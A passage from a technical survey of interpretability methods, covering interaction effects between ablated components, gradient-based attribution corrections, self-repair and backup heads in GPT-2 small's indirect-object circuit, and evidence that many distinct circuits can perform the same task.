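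A researcher can miss important parts even when the agreement is close. With swapped names, all four induction heads rank outside the top 26 under noising, even though head 5.5 ranks second when the names are different. The swap keeps the interactions small partly because it leaves much of the mechanism unchanged.

Interactions are also rare in the compiled transformers used to test discovery methods. The usual compiler stores each program variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Interactions can arise only when an operation combines the patched component's output with something else that differs between the inputs, for example by comparing two counts. In 99 of the 129 compiled programs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair. A method that recovers these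 circuits perfectly may still fail on a trained model with strong interactions.

### Interactions between sets of parts

The effect of ablating two parts together has a similar breakdown:

joint effect = effect of A + effect of B + cross term.

The cross term is the change in one part's noising effect when the other part is also noised. It is +1 in the OR structure, where noising either part alone has no effect but noising both has an effect of 1 (1 = 0 + 0 + 1). It is −1 in the AND structure, where noising either part or both has an effect of 1 (1 = 1 + 1 − 1). INT has the opposite signs because it measures how A's effect changes as the rest of the model becomes clean, while the cross term measures how it changes as B loses its clean activity. In a full network, INT and the cross term need not be opposites, since ablating B leaves many other components on the clean input.

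Partial redundancy gives a cross term between these extremes. On the task where GPT-2 small completes a year with a later one, ablating MLP 1 lowered the model's preference for valid years by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, so the two MLPs seem to overlap in function. MLP 0 has negative cross terms with each of the next three MLPs, as expected if those MLPs depend on its output.

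Again, the sign of the cross term needs careful interpretation when a part is harmful. In the IOI task, noising head 10.7 raises the logit difference by 1.25, but by only 0.62 if head 8.6 is already ablated. The cross term is positive, at about 0.63, because head 10.7 does more harm when head 8.6 is working, not because the two heads stand in for each other.

A larger set has one cross term for every subset of two or more parts. The IOI circuit has far too many to measure one by one, but their total is easy to calculate. The separate noising effects of the 26 heads add up to 5.66, while ablating the heads together lowers the logit difference by 4.75, so the cross terms sum to −0.91. Individual terms can be large even when the total is small, because positive and negative terms can cancel.

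Ablating all 144 heads in the model lowers the logit difference by only 3.68, less than ablating the 26 circuit heads alone. This was the case on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit costs 1.44 by itself, so the cross term between the circuit and the other heads must be negative:

4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 ≈ 3.68.

The other heads help the model choose the right name when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong one when the circuit is removed. Ablating them then raises the logit difference by 1.08. Shi and colleagues had found the same pattern for edges, and the cross term measures its strength for heads.

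The effect of ablating every candidate is therefore not a strict upper limit. If 3.68 were used as the limit for the IOI circuit, the circuit would account for 129% of the available effect. A result so far above 100% suggests that the circuit interacts strongly with the components outside it.

### Fourteen times the average effect

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports a much larger gap between separate and joint ablations. Ye trained ten small transformers, each with 16 heads and four MLPs, to sort lists of three to seven numbers, and tested them on longer lists. Ye ranked the parts by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, and again by how much accuracy fell when each was ablated alone, then selected those that ranked at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation. Ablating one selected part lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average,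 while ablating all of a model's selected parts together lowered it by 43.8 points, about 14 times as much.

The factor of 14 overstates the interaction, because it compares the joint loss with the average loss per part, not with the sum of those losses. Ye's selection rule picked 35 heads across the ten models, an average of 3.5 per model. If he ablated about that many together, the separate losses would add up to roughly 11 points, and the joint loss would be about four times that. The result also varied greatly between models. In one, the average loss from a single ablation was 9 points and the joint loss only 14, which is no sign of redundancy. In another, ablating the parts one at a time slightly raised accuracy on average, while ablating them together reduced it from 73% to zero.

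Part of the gap may come from how Ye scored the lists. A list counted as correct only if every number was in the right place, so several small disruptions could each leave accuracy almost unchanged but ruin it together. Repeating the test with logit differences as the score would help distinguish this scoring effect from redundancy between the parts.

Ye concludes that gradients overstate the importance of these parts. But the joint result suggests that single ablations understate it, at least for the parts as a group. Neither ranking can show that a group is essential when each of its members is dispensable.

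### Why gradient scores miss these parts

Ye measured how sensitive the loss is to a part's weights, whereas EAP uses gradients with respect to activity. EAP usually scores parts in an OR structure too low. In the toy OR gate, the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which stays at 1 once x exceeds 1. On the clean input, x is 2, so the gradient is zero and both heads get a score of zero.

Hanna and colleagues address this problem with EAP-IG, which combines EAP with integrated gradients by averaging the gradients over several steps between the corrupted and clean inputs. In the OR gate, x moves from 0 to 2, and the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. With many steps, each head would get a score of 0.5. Each head in the AND gate would also get 0.5, so EAP-IG can detect both kinds of part but cannot distinguish between them.

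How much EAP-IG improves on EAP depends on the task. For subject-verb agreement, EAP found only unfaithful circuits below 1,000 edges, partly because it missed the edge from the input to the first MLP, which EAP-IG found. On IOI, circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on exact patching quickly exceeded 0.8. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight path between the two inputs with one that adapts to avoid flat regions, and reports more faithful circuits.

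Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) show in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that attention can also create an OR structure. A head's attention weights come from a softmax and always sum to 1. Suppose the weights on three positions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values at those positions are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. If a researcher ablates the attention score of the first position, its weight moves to the second and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only if the researcher ablates both scores, which moves the attention to the third position. The gradient with respect to each score is also zero here.

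Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, uses a flatter softmax when calculating gradients, so the third position gets some weight and the first two get non-zero scores. They chose this change because it approximated the effect of ablating several scores together. GIM achieved the best results in their comparison on the MIB benchmark.

Other corrections are meant to give more accurate estimates of the effect of patching a single part. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) add a term for the curvature of the score along the patch. For the five most important components on IOI in GPT-2, this lowered the average error from 18.1% to 12.0% of the range of true effects. Applying the correction in five smaller steps lowered it to 3.0%. But in Pythia-410M, the single-step version raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5% because the patches were too large for the approximation. Using five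 steps lowered it to 18.0%.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) patches a sample of components exactly and uses the typical error in their estimates to correct the estimates for the other components. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17–26% compared with spending the same computation only on exact patches of the components with the largest estimates.

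Estimating single effects more accurately does not reveal an OR structure, because the exact noising effect of each head in the OR gate is zero and the gradient estimate is already correct. Zhang and Wang note that patching components jointly adds a curvature term for every pair, so the number of calculations needed to measure these terms grows with the square of the number of components. Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate single effects do not guarantee a faithful circuit.

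Which correction is better therefore depends on the question. Zhang and Wang found that GIM predicted single-component effects worse than ordinary gradient estimates did on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. This is partly expected, because GIM is meant to estimate the effect of changing several components together.

### Testing both directions and then groups

A researcher who finds a weak effect can first noise and denoise each part on the same prompt pairs, then use the results to choose what to test next. Noising and denoising all 144 heads in GPT-2 small takes 288 patched runs per pair, plus one clean and one corrupted run.

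| Noising effect | Denoising effect | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | The part contributes largely by itself | Check whether the effects of several parts add up |
| Weak | Strong | Other parts can do the same job | Noise the part together with likely stand-ins |
| Strong | Weak | The part needs others to be active | Denoise it together with its likely partners |
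| Weak | Weak | The part is irrelevant, or several parts hide its role | Noise and denoise groups from the proposed mechanism |

Researchers should group parts by their hypothesized function, for example by putting together heads that seem to copy the same kind of token. In the IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues examined, edges into the same OR gate almost always came from heads with the same role, while AND gates usually combined different roles. Induction heads, for example, needed input from both duplicate token and previous token heads. Researchers then compare each group's joint effect with the sum of its members' separate effects, and do the same for matched random groups.

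Testing every combination of parts soon becomes impossible. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, 487,344 groups of three and about 2 × 10^43 possible sets. Testing only the pairs can miss parts that matter. If any one of three parts can produce the output on its own, noising one or two of them has no effect, and only noising all three shows that they matter.

One shortcut is to ablate a group that the researcher already suspects and then measure every other part again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that the change in a part's effect on the logits combines all its interactions with the ablated group, from pairs to larger combinations. For a group of three heads in GPT-2 small, a researcher would test each of the other 141 heads only twice, once with the three heads present and once with them ablated. This method finds only interactions with the chosen group. If the researcher ablates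 one of three interchangeable parts, the other two can still stand in for each other, so neither will show a larger effect.

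## Checking whether the model repairs itself

When part A of a model is ablated, another part B can compensate in two ways. In passive redundancy, B's output is the same with or without A and is already enough for the behaviour. In self-repair, B's output changes after the ablation and restores some of what A supplied. Both produce the same noising results as an OR structure. To tell them apart, a researcher can ablate A while freezing B at its output from the intact run, so that B's output cannot change.

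| Intervention | Passive redundancy | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | Behaviour survives | Behaviour survives |
| Ablate A and B | Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails |
| Ablate A and freeze B | Behaviour survives | Behaviour fails |

A weak result means different things for the circuit depending on whether the part that compensates for the ablation was already active. A passively redundant part already performs the same function in the intact model, so a circuit that omits it is incomplete. A part that becomes active only after an ablation may contribute almost nothing in the intact model, so a circuit that omits it can describe that model correctly and still fail a test of completeness.

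### Backup heads, the Hydra effect and ordinary text

Researchers first noticed self-repair in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues counted a head as a backup if its direct effect on the logit difference reached 2% after they ablated the name movers. Only four of the eight backups (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave like name movers. They suspected that the cause of self-repair was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and could train it not to depend on any one of them.

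McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time. For most layers and prompts, the ablation did less damage than the loss of the layer's own contribution to the answer, although they had expected at least as much because it might also disrupt later layers. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

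These experiments covered narrow tasks, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of their models. They found partial and very uneven repair in the later layers of several model families. The model could compensate almost fully for the loss of a head on one token and hardly at all on another, and on some tokens it did better without the head.

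Rushing and Nanda conclude that components differ so much in importance that an important one will usually still stand out after repair hides much of its measured effect. Repair is more likely to change which components are judged important when they are borderline, or when the task is narrow and repair is nearly complete. The IOI task appears to be one of these narrow tasks, so it is a poor guide to how much repair to expect elsewhere.

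### Direct effect, total effect and the gap between them

A component's direct effect is the change in the score when only that component's own contribution to the final sum changes and everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is the change when all later components recompute, as in an ordinary ablation. The gap between the two measures repair:

repair = loss expected from the direct effect − loss observed after the ablation.

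In Rushing and Nanda's example, a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, or 60% of the head's direct effect.

Direct contributions to the logits add up, so a component whose output stays the same cannot make up for the loss of another's direct contribution. A positive gap therefore shows that something later in the network changed. Passive redundancy can hide only a component's indirect effects. For example, two heads may both signal that "John" is repeated when the later heads need only one of the signals.

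In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues measured both effects for the name movers in GPT-2 small, using zero ablation and a single sentence template. The table shows how much each group of components contributed directly to the logit difference. The fourth row is the total minus the heads' contributions.

| Source | Intact | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
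| 8 backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Everything else, including MLPs | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name movers' direct effect predicts a loss of 2.52, but the observed loss is 0.28, so later changes restored 2.24, or 89%. The backup heads supplied only about half of this. The rest came from heads not labelled as backups, which together went from favouring the wrong name to slightly favouring the right one. These include the two negative name movers, which probably account for much of the change.

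The gap between direct and total effects is a net figure. If an ablation also disrupts later components that needed the lost output, the extra damage can cancel out the repair, so a gap of zero doesn't show that no repair occurred. The gap is also a poor measure of repair for early components, which act almost entirely through later ones. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects even though those layers had almost no direct effect.

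A positive gap is also ambiguous, because either a backup took over the ablated component's function or a later component stopped cancelling its output. Suppose a component adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the first removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula gives a repair of 0.7, even though nothing replaced the lost function. McGrath and colleagues call this kind of cancellation "erasure". In this case, the weak total effect accurately measures the component's net contribution to the intact model. If a backup had instead supplied the missing 0.7, the weak effect would understate the component's role.

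### Four ways a loss can be restored

**Layer norm.** Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. An ablation often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and every remaining contribution grows. For a head with nothing after it except this step, Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (S ÷ S′ − 1) × intact logit + (S ÷ S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

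The same formula holds for a difference between two logits. If the intact difference is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S ÷ S′ is 1.02, the difference changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale makes the measured effect more than a third smaller than the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. The scale changed in this direction on 91% of tokens when they replaced the head's activity with activity from other text, 99% when they used means and 100% when they used zeros. Across models, they estimate that rescaling restores roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. They call this a rough indication, partly because they had to limit each token's figure to between 0 and 100% to keep extreme ratios from dominating the average. They advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or to hold the scale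 fixed.

Rescaling cannot explain the name mover result. The name movers contribute 2.52 to the intact model's logit difference. Only about 0.05 remains without that contribution, and even doubling the remainder would restore only about another 0.05.

When a head is ablated, a later backup head can start performing its function. Backup head 10.6 puts 0.29 of its attention on the right name but contributes only 0.07 to the logit difference in the intact model. Ablating the name movers raises its contribution to 0.21.

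The label "backup" may be misleading, because Rushing and Nanda found that such heads also move names on ordinary text. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names on the IOI task too. They suggest that several heads can perform the same task, and that the earliest one to perform it also signals to later heads that they don't need to. In support, they found heads that contribute less when a copy of their own output is added to their input. But they also mention that heads with more basic functions, such as induction heads, did not seem to be repaired, which is evidence against this explanation as a general account.

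The negative name movers lower the logits of names that earlier heads have promoted, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are removed. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues replaced what the two negative heads receive from the name movers with activity from a prompt containing three different names. The heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and the first "John". Their attention to the two names differed by 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

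Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that a head can even switch from harming the behaviour to helping it. Ablating head 10.7 normally raises the logit difference, but ablating it after the name movers have been ablated lowers the difference by 0.27.

Late MLPs often lower the logit of the token the model is about to predict, and they lower it less when an ablation removes the component that promoted that token. "The Hydra Effect" reports that when the attention layer at layer 23 of 32 in Chinchilla 7B was ablated, its direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the response of later layers. Almost all of that response came from MLPs suppressing the answer less. Some of the most predictable repair in the study therefore comes from weaker suppression rather than from other components taking over the ablated layer's role.

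Rushing and Nanda traced the effect to individual neurons. They ablated a late head in Llama-7B, and in over 40% of the cases where the head mattered most, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the final MLP made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. The neurons differ from prompt to prompt. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens, so a researcher cannot prepare a fixed list of neurons to freeze.

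Cancellation is also common without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the directions in which layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to write partly in the opposite direction to the layer before it. When they scaled down the earlier layer's output, the later layer opposed it less, and when they removed that output, some later layers wrote in its direction instead. In these families, ablating a layer may have a weak effect partly because the next layer would have reversed some of its output anyway. The pattern is absent in GPT-2, so it does not bear on the IOI circuit.

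### Conditional co-ablation

The gap between direct and total effect shows that something changed, but not which components a researcher should test next. Gong and colleagues search for them by scoring how much each head's effect grows after the ablation of a chosen set:

growth = size of the candidate's effect with the set ablated − size of its effect in the intact model.

The size of an effect covers the whole output. If v(t) is the change in the logit of token t, p(t) is that token's probability in the intact model and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities, then

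size = sum over all tokens of p(t) × (v(t) − v̄)²,

averaged over the prompts. A change that shifts all logits equally scores zero. The method does not need to know the right answer, but the researcher has to supply the set to ablate first.

To show why effects in the intact model are not enough, Gong and colleagues construct an OR gate in which a dormant backup is indistinguishable from an irrelevant part. Let q be 1 if the chosen set is present and 0 if it is not, and let b be the backup's activity. The strength of the behaviour is

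q + (1 − q) × b.

In the intact model, q and b are both 1, so the backup's ablation effect and gradient are both zero. Both are also zero for an irrelevant part n with an activity of 1. No score computed for one part at a time in the intact model can separate b from n. When the set is ablated, q is 0 and the strength equals b, so ablating the backup as well destroys the behaviour, while ablating n still does nothing.

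Because b is 1 throughout, freezing the backup at its intact activity would not harm the behaviour, so the redundancy is passive. A large growth score therefore identifies parts that can cover for the ablated set, but only a freezing test can show whether they do so by changing their activity.

### What the method found in the IOI circuit

Gong and colleagues chose the three name movers in GPT-2 small as the heads to ablate and ranked the other 141 heads. They scored each ranking by how well it placed the eight documented backups above the rest. They also ablated the name movers, froze the top eight heads in each ranking at their outputs from the intact model, and measured how much further the logit difference fell.

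| Ranking | AUC for the documented backups | Further loss with its top eight frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effect | 0.941 | 0.90 |
| AtP*, the best gradient method for the intact model | 0.665 | 1.36 |
| Size of effect after ablating the name movers | 0.758 | 0.03 |
| Co-activation with the name movers | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| The eight documented backups themselves | – | 0.57 |

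The growth score clearly beats the intact-model scores for single heads, but its AUC of 0.941 is less impressive than it sounds because only eight of the 141 heads are documented backups. Four of those eight are among the top eight heads by growth. All eight are in the last three layers, but the method does not simply favour late heads, since its AUC was still 0.909 when Gong and colleagues ranked only heads from those layers. Rescaling did not produce the result either, since holding the layer norm scale fixed raised the AUC to 0.983.

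The control for the choice of set is stronger evidence. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage they caused, the size of the change in the output and their depth in the network. Replacing the name movers with these sets gave an average AUC of only 0.40. The backups therefore become more important after the loss of the name movers specifically, not after any disturbance of the same size.

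However, co-activation scores almost as well without any ablation. It ranks heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers across prompts. Finding these eight heads is therefore not in itself evidence for the ablation-based method. This result does not contradict the proof, which covers only scores computed from each part separately.

Freezing the documented backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which confirms that they respond to the ablation. If they were passively redundant, freezing them would have had no effect. Their combined direct contribution had risen by 1.11, so other components seem to have offset about half of the loss from freezing, and self-repair therefore affects this test too. The backups also responded gradually. As Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers down in steps of 25%, the backups' output grew by 4%, 8%, 11% and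 finally 15%.

A large freezing loss does not show that the frozen heads are backups, though. The top eight heads for AtP* include none of the documented backups, yet freezing them produced a loss of 1.36. Freezing a negative name mover has a similar effect, because the head then keeps suppressing the right name. Losses for the random sets also varied widely, with an average of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.37.

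Joint ablation gave a clearer result. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28 and ablating the eight backups lowered it by 0.30, but ablating all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30. That is nearly twice 0.67, the sum of the effects of ablating each head separately. About half of the model's original preference for the right name remained, so these eleven heads are not the whole mechanism.

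Gong and colleagues then used a completeness test to check whether the heads they found improve the circuit. The loss from removing the name movers differed by 0.47 between the full model and a circuit without backups. Adding the top eight heads by growth reduced the difference to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50. The difference for the documented circuit was 0.30. Adding the heads with the largest effects after the ablation gave the smallest difference, 0.18, although only one of them is a documented backup. A circuit can therefore match the full model's loss on this test without containing the right heads.

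### Weaker evidence outside the name movers

No other circuit has documented backups to check results against, so Gong and colleagues froze candidate heads one at a time after an ablation and used the resulting loss to measure how much repair each head did. They did this for four groups of heads, with three prompt formats each, and compared the losses with the growth scores on different prompts.

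The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.047 to 0.201. It was about 0.20 for name movers and for induction heads, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate token heads. With correlations this low, a high growth score is a reason to test a head but a poor measure of how much repair it does.

They also tested induction heads in eight models outside the GPT-2 family. In all eight, ablating the main induction heads along with the ten heads with the highest growth scores did more damage than ablating them along with ten random heads. But AtP*, which had missed the IOI backups, did about equally well on average. Measuring growth therefore has a clear advantage only where the backups are nearly dormant, as in the IOI task.

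### Do the backup heads really take over?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues cast doubt on some of the documented backups. They noised each backup twice, once with the name movers intact and once with the name movers also noised, and measured how far the logit difference fell. The last column adds their interaction effect to the effect in the intact model.

| Head | Behaviour reported by Wang and colleagues | Effect with name movers intact | Effect with name movers noised |
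|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| 10.2 | Attends to both names and writes both | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| 11.9 | Attends to both names and writes both | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit | 0.336 | 0.364 |
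| 11.2 | Attends to the first "John" and promotes it | −0.359 | 0.237 |

Three of the four heads that look most like name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are ablated. The separate effects of all eight heads add up to 0.45 with the name movers intact and 1.51 after the ablation, but the four that look most like name movers account for only a tenth of this increase. More than half comes from head 11.2, which harms the behaviour in the intact model and helps it after the ablation.

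The two papers measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the tripling of the backups' direct contribution. Gong and colleagues recorded what the heads write towards the right name, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed each head and let later components respond. Head 10.10 could write more after the loss of the name movers and still have the same total effect if later heads offset its removal. Gong and colleagues also used zeros as replacement values, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activity from prompts with three different names.

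The growth ranking reflects the choice between the two names less directly, because it counts changes in every token's logit. For each documented backup head, less than 1% of the measured effect lies along the difference between "Mary" and "John". A head can therefore rank highly without becoming more important for choosing the right name.

The papers agree that the backup heads as a group carry out repair. When Gong and colleagues measured total effects on the logit difference, the average loss from ablating one backup rose from 0.046 to 0.102 after they ablated the name movers. The papers also agree about head 10.6, whose direct contribution rises by 0.14 and whose total effect rises by about 0.10. The different measures give conflicting results only about which individual heads carry out the repair.

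Some heads labelled as backups may not be backups, because Wang and colleagues selected heads by the size of their effect after the ablation, and a head can pass that threshold without any growth. Head 10.10 is a plausible example. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues restored its clean activity in a corrupted run, it brought back more of the preference for the right name than any other head except the three name movers, so it may work alongside them even without the ablation. To check heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, a researcher could measure the direct and total effects of each before and after the ablation, using the same prompts and the same replacement value. A rise in the direct effect alone would mean that later components offset the takeover, and no rise in either would mean that the head is not a backup. The repair of the IOI circuit is well established, but until someone makes these measurements,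 the three labels are not a reliable standard for testing new methods.

### Testing for repair after a weak result

A researcher who suspects that repair has hidden a component's role can test for it in five steps:

1. **Measure the gap.** Compare the component's direct and total effects on the same prompts, using activity from other prompts instead of zeros. If the total effect is as large as the direct effect, there is no net repair.
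2. **Find where the gap comes from.** Record every later component's direct contribution in the intact and ablated runs. Separate those that add more to the right answer from those that subtract less, and repeat the ablation with the layer norm scale fixed.
3. **Freeze the later components.** Freezing all of them, along with the scale, should produce a loss equal to the direct effect. If it does not, there is probably an error in the code. Then freeze only the suspected backups.
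4. **Co-ablate.** Ablate the component together with the suspected backups and compare the loss with the sum of their separate effects.
5. **Run matched controls.** Repeat the freezing and joint ablation with other heads from the same layers. Also ablate unrelated components that do as much damage as the original one, and check that the same backups do not appear.

The researcher should test the suspected backups on held-out prompts and consider how much repair would be needed to explain the result. In the middle layers of Chinchilla 7B, later components made up for about 70% of the loss, and a similar repair could reduce an expected loss of 1.0 to 0.3. If the observed loss is 0.02, repair would have to be almost complete, and the freezing and joint ablation results need to be correspondingly strong.

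These steps work best for late components, which write directly to the logits. For an earlier component, a researcher can measure the activity of a later component that depends on it instead of the logit difference. After ablating an induction head, for example, the researcher could measure how much attention the name movers pay to the repeated name. If that attention stays low, something has compensated for the lost induction head before the signal reaches the name movers, so the researcher can freeze the heads in between.

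## Checking whether the circuit is one of many that can do the task

A circuit can produce a behaviour perfectly on its own and still not be what the intact model relies on. Other sets of parts may work equally well alone, and some may work only because ablating the rest of the model changes how they behave. Removing such a circuit from the intact model can have a weak effect even if no backup heads take over.

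### Two IOI circuits that share few edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for IOI circuits that overlap as little as possible. They learned a mask over the model's roughly 32,500 edges to find one circuit, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. The second search minimises

task error + a × edges kept + b × performance of the complement + c × edges reused,

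where a, b and c set the strength of each penalty. Ablated edges carry zeros. A circuit gets a prompt right if it gives the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one, so guessing would score 50%.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of its complement | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Together the two circuits contain 2,351 different edges and share only 96 of them (4.1%). Two random sets of edges of these sizes would share about 46. Without the penalty, two searches that differed only in their random seed found circuits that overlapped by 18.5%, so a researcher who only reran the search would have underestimated how different two working circuits can be. On eight other tasks, the penalised search found pairs of circuits that overlapped by 5–11%.

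The circuits differ mainly in their wiring. Each uses around 70% of the model's nodes. Of the nodes in either circuit, 64% are in both, compared with about 54% expected by chance. The result is therefore a problem for claims about particular edges, but it provides little evidence against a claim that a certain head takes part in the task.

How much the circuits vary also depends on what they have to reproduce. With a different mask-learning method, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6% when the circuits only had to choose the right name, but by 34% when they had to match the model's whole output distribution. ACDC also compares whole distributions, but its circuits still varied when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. Of the 608 edges found in at least one of these circuits, 174 were in all of them.

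### Do many mechanisms run side by side?

Chen and colleagues conclude that many mechanisms for the same task are active in the model during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which become active only after an ablation. They consider a discovered circuit a real mechanism but only one of many, and think researchers should stop looking for a single correct one.

The accuracy of the complements seems inconsistent with this reading. If circuit B were a separate working mechanism, the model should still do the task without circuit A. But ablating A reduces accuracy to the level of guessing, even though it leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place. This result is not an independent test, because B might depend on the 96 edges it shares with A, and the search also rewards circuits whose complement fails. Ablating only the 1,062 edges that belong to A alone would be a fairer test.

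They also offer a proof that such pairs of circuits exist. The proof assumes that each edge contributes separately to the output and that these contributions add up. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, some circuits must produce nearly the same output, and with enough circuits, two of these will have little overlap. This shows that the two circuits agree with each other, but the proof assumes that they also agree with the full model.

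The counting condition is also hard to meet, because the number of distinguishable outputs grows exponentially with the number of prompts. With the 156 removable contributions used in the proof, GPT-2 small has at most 2^156 circuits, while the proof's upper bound on the number of outputs is at least 2^n for n prompts. The guarantee therefore cannot cover more than about 155 prompts. The experiments are much better evidence for non-unique circuits than the proof is.

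### The three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues also looked for a core that all the circuits share. Twenty penalised searches gave circuits of 929 edges on average, with only 11 edges common to all of them. Those 11 edges alone scored over 90% on the IOI task. An exhaustive search within them then found a circuit of just three edges with an accuracy of 86.7%:

input → MLP 0 → value input of head 10.7 → output.

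A head's value input determines what it copies, while its query and key inputs determine where it attends. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, so in the intact model it attends to "Mary", the right answer, and lowers its logit. In the three-edge circuit it has no query or key input, so it should attend evenly to the whole prompt. "John" appears twice, so the head would lower the logit of "John" more than that of "Mary". This would explain how a head that normally hinders the task can perform it alone, and it would mean that the circuit and the intact model use different mechanisms.

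To check whether the edges were necessary, Chen and colleagues removed them from the otherwise intact model. Accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher when they removed any one edge, but fell to about 31% when they removed any two. This is strange because the three edges lie on a single path, and removing one already cuts it. The fall after a second removal must come from the edges' other effects on the network. At 31% accuracy, the damaged model usually chooses the wrong name rather than choosing at random.

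When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges, the search could not find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task. It succeeded when they split the prompts by the order of the names, and they take this as evidence that no edge is essential. But the split makes the task easier, because the answer is always the first name in the prompt in one half and always the second in the other. A circuit can therefore use position to answer correctly without detecting which name occurs twice.

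### Parts that cancel each other out

Two circuits that share no parts can each reproduce the model perfectly without being separate mechanisms. Suppose that six parts contribute 5, 4, 2, −2, −3 and −3 to a logit difference of 3. The parts contributing 5 and −2 add up to 3, and so do the parts contributing 4, 2 and one of the −3s.

| Parts left in place | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| All six | 3 |
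| Circuit A: 5, −2 | 3 |
| Circuit B: 4, 2, −3 | 3 |
| Everything except A: 4, 2, −3, −3 | 0 |
| Everything except B: 5, −2, −3 | 0 |

Each circuit is fully sufficient, and removing either one destroys the behaviour. Chen and colleagues observed the same. This example has only one computation, a sum of contributions from all six parts. Circuit A looks sufficient because the contributions of the other four parts happen to add up to zero. A graph with thousands of edges has a vast number of possible combinations, so a search can find a tiny circuit by ablating important parts whose effects cancel.

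Ablating random subsets of the complement can expose this. With circuit A in place, ablating only the parts that contribute 4 and 2 gives a logit difference of −3, while ablating only the two parts that contribute −3 each gives 9. If the researcher flips a coin to decide whether to ablate each part of the complement, the average is still 3, but the standard deviation is about 3.1. The test therefore has to measure the error in each run, not just the average result. A gentler version multiplies each part's activity by a random number between 0 and 1 instead of removing it.

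A stricter test searches for the subset whose ablation does the most damage. It should use the same subset for a whole batch of prompts, because choosing a subset for each prompt could make even a good circuit fail due to noise in individual prompts. The researcher can also use random or worst-case ablations during discovery to avoid favouring circuits that depend on effects that happen to cancel.

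The example also shows what a weak necessity test can rule out. If contributions simply add up and ablating everything leaves zero, then

effect of ablating the circuit = intact value − value of the complement = value of the circuit alone.

If the effects of a model's parts simply added up, removing a circuit that keeps 100% of the behaviour when run alone would eliminate all of that behaviour. High faithfulness combined with a weak effect from removal therefore means that they do not simply add up. The model may have a parallel mechanism or repair itself, or the circuit may behave differently when it runs alone.

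### Circuits that the search creates

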